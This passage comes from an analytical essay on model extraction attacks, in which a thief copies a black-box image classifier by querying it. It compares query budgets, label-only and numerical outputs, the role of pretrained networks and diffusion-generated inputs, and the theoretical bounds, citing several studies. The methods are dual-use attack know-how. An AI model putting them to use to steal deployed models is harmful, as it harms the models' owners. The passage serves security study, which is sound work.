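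These images were the target's own training set, the most useful data a thief could have. Images from elsewhere may help less, but recent results suggest that the thief doesn't need to collect natural images. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* compares its attack with five earlier ones that used artificial inputs. With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the earlier attacks reached between 10.7% and 13.4% accuracy, when guessing would give about 10%. The new attack reached 88.8% with the same number of queries because its images came from a public image generator that had already learned what photographs look like. Results from attacks that used only labels also suggest that natural images aren't necessary. In the undefended runs by Chen, Zhu and colleagues and by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 50,000 natural images and eight million artificial ones led to almost the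 same accuracy, although the two attacks also differed in other ways.

This qualifies the finding of Shafran and colleagues. Knowledge of the target's kind of data still determines how many queries a copy takes, but a thief can now get much of that knowledge from a public model. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks were highly effective when the thief used data from the same problem domain as the target's, which are widely available for images. They also found that attacks worked better when the thief's data were more complex than the target's training data.

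The worst-case theory also leaves out the advantage of pretrained features. Most image classifiers are adapted from a public network trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, and a thief can start from a similar network. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), an early reply to Orekondy and colleagues, pointed out that their attack assumes access to full probabilities and publicly available pretrained networks. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the reply found that copies did well even when their architecture differed from the target's, provided both networks had been pretrained.

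Oliynyk and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. Two of their targets share an architecture with 21 million weights, but one was trained from random weights and the other from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Copies that started from random weights matched the first target more closely than the second. The pretrained target was more accurate, at 97.1% against 93.6%, and more accurate targets generally allow higher fidelity, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Evidently, something the pretrained target had learned from ImageNet was harder to copy from its labels alone.

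*Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) reports a related result for Indoor-67, a collection of indoor scenes in 67 classes. The targets were public pretrained networks to which the owner had added only a final linear layer. With budgets of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries, thieves' copies agreed more with targets built on large, general-purpose pretrained networks than with targets built on ResNets, an older design, and the gap was smaller at the lower budgets. The copy was a ViT-B/16, one of the newer designs, so the advantage may come from the copy's similarity to the target, the target's accuracy or both.

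A thief who knew the target's features would only have to copy a linear layer. ViT-B/16 turns each image into 768 numbers, so a linear layer for 67 classes has 51,456 weights, compared with about 86 million in the whole network. A label from 67 classes carries at most 6.1 bits, so 20,000 labels carry at most about 121,000 bits, or 2.4 per weight in the linear layer. That is enough for a rough copy of the layer but not of the whole network. As with kernel classifiers, the thief still couldn't reach the fast rate for linear classifiers by the usual route, because real images don't produce every possible list of 768 features.

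### Are trained networks simpler?

In theory, the minimum number of queries needed in the worst case grows with the number of weights. Shafran and colleagues found that the target's size hardly affected the attack's success, which suggests that the number of queries depends more on the task than on the target's size. Oliynyk and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their own experiments and proposed reporting queries per image in the target's training set instead of queries per weight. The 4,000-query copy of the CIFAR-10 network used 0.08 queries per training image.

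A large network can be simple, though, and no one expects ordinary training to produce networks like the hardest ones to copy, which store random digits in their weights. Jagielski and colleagues cite a theorem about learners that use only averages over the data, as gradient descent does. The number of samples such a learner needs to copy a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with depth. But thieves have used gradient descent to copy trained networks with dozens of layers using thousands of queries.

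None of these studies tested the effect of simplicity separately. A suitable test would train two targets of the same design on the same images, one with the real labels and one with shuffled labels. Large networks can memorize shuffled labels, which have no pattern for the thief to exploit. By the counting argument for ten classes, the thief would need at least 38,000 labels to match the second target on at least 90% of its 50,000 training images. On new images, the best thief in the table came within 11% of a target trained on real labels after 250 queries. The difference in the number of queries needed to copy the two targets would measure how much of the saving comes from the regularity of the labels.

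### Why labels stop halving the error

Retrained copies probably improve slowly because a ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces, and a label near one piece gives little information about the others. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so every label helps to locate all of it.

The measured curves don't test this explanation, because the thief in those experiments queried randomly chosen photographs. Learning from random inputs is slow even for a linear target, since the number of labels needed grows as d/ε. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026), the thief sends random queries to logistic regression models for seven data sets. Reaching 2% disagreement on held-out inputs took between five and 200 times as many queries with labels alone as when each answer also included the nearest point with the opposite label. Each of these models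 has a single flat boundary, and the thief had difficulty because the labels of random inputs give so little information about where it lies.

To separate the two causes, one would have to choose the queries well and see whether the rate on a network is still slow. The available evidence suggests it would be. On the small networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested, queries near the boundary did hardly better than random ones, and Shafran and colleagues likewise found that the choice of queries mattered less than the data. But these results don't rule out a better strategy, and the lower bounds of order 1/ε apply only to the hardest networks.

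Results with numerical outputs suggest that a network's structure is only part of what makes copying difficult. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer from exact outputs instead of labels. They used about 150,000 queries for 12,500 weights and about 1.2 million for 100,000, or 12 queries per weight in both cases. The copies gave the same label as their targets on at least 99.98% of the MNIST test images. So when each answer is a precise number, the query count can be proportional to the number of weights even though the network has many flat pieces. With labels alone, Ito and colleagues used about 390,000 queries per weight on their four-layer networks. The networks differ in depth, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the labels and how much from the extra layers.
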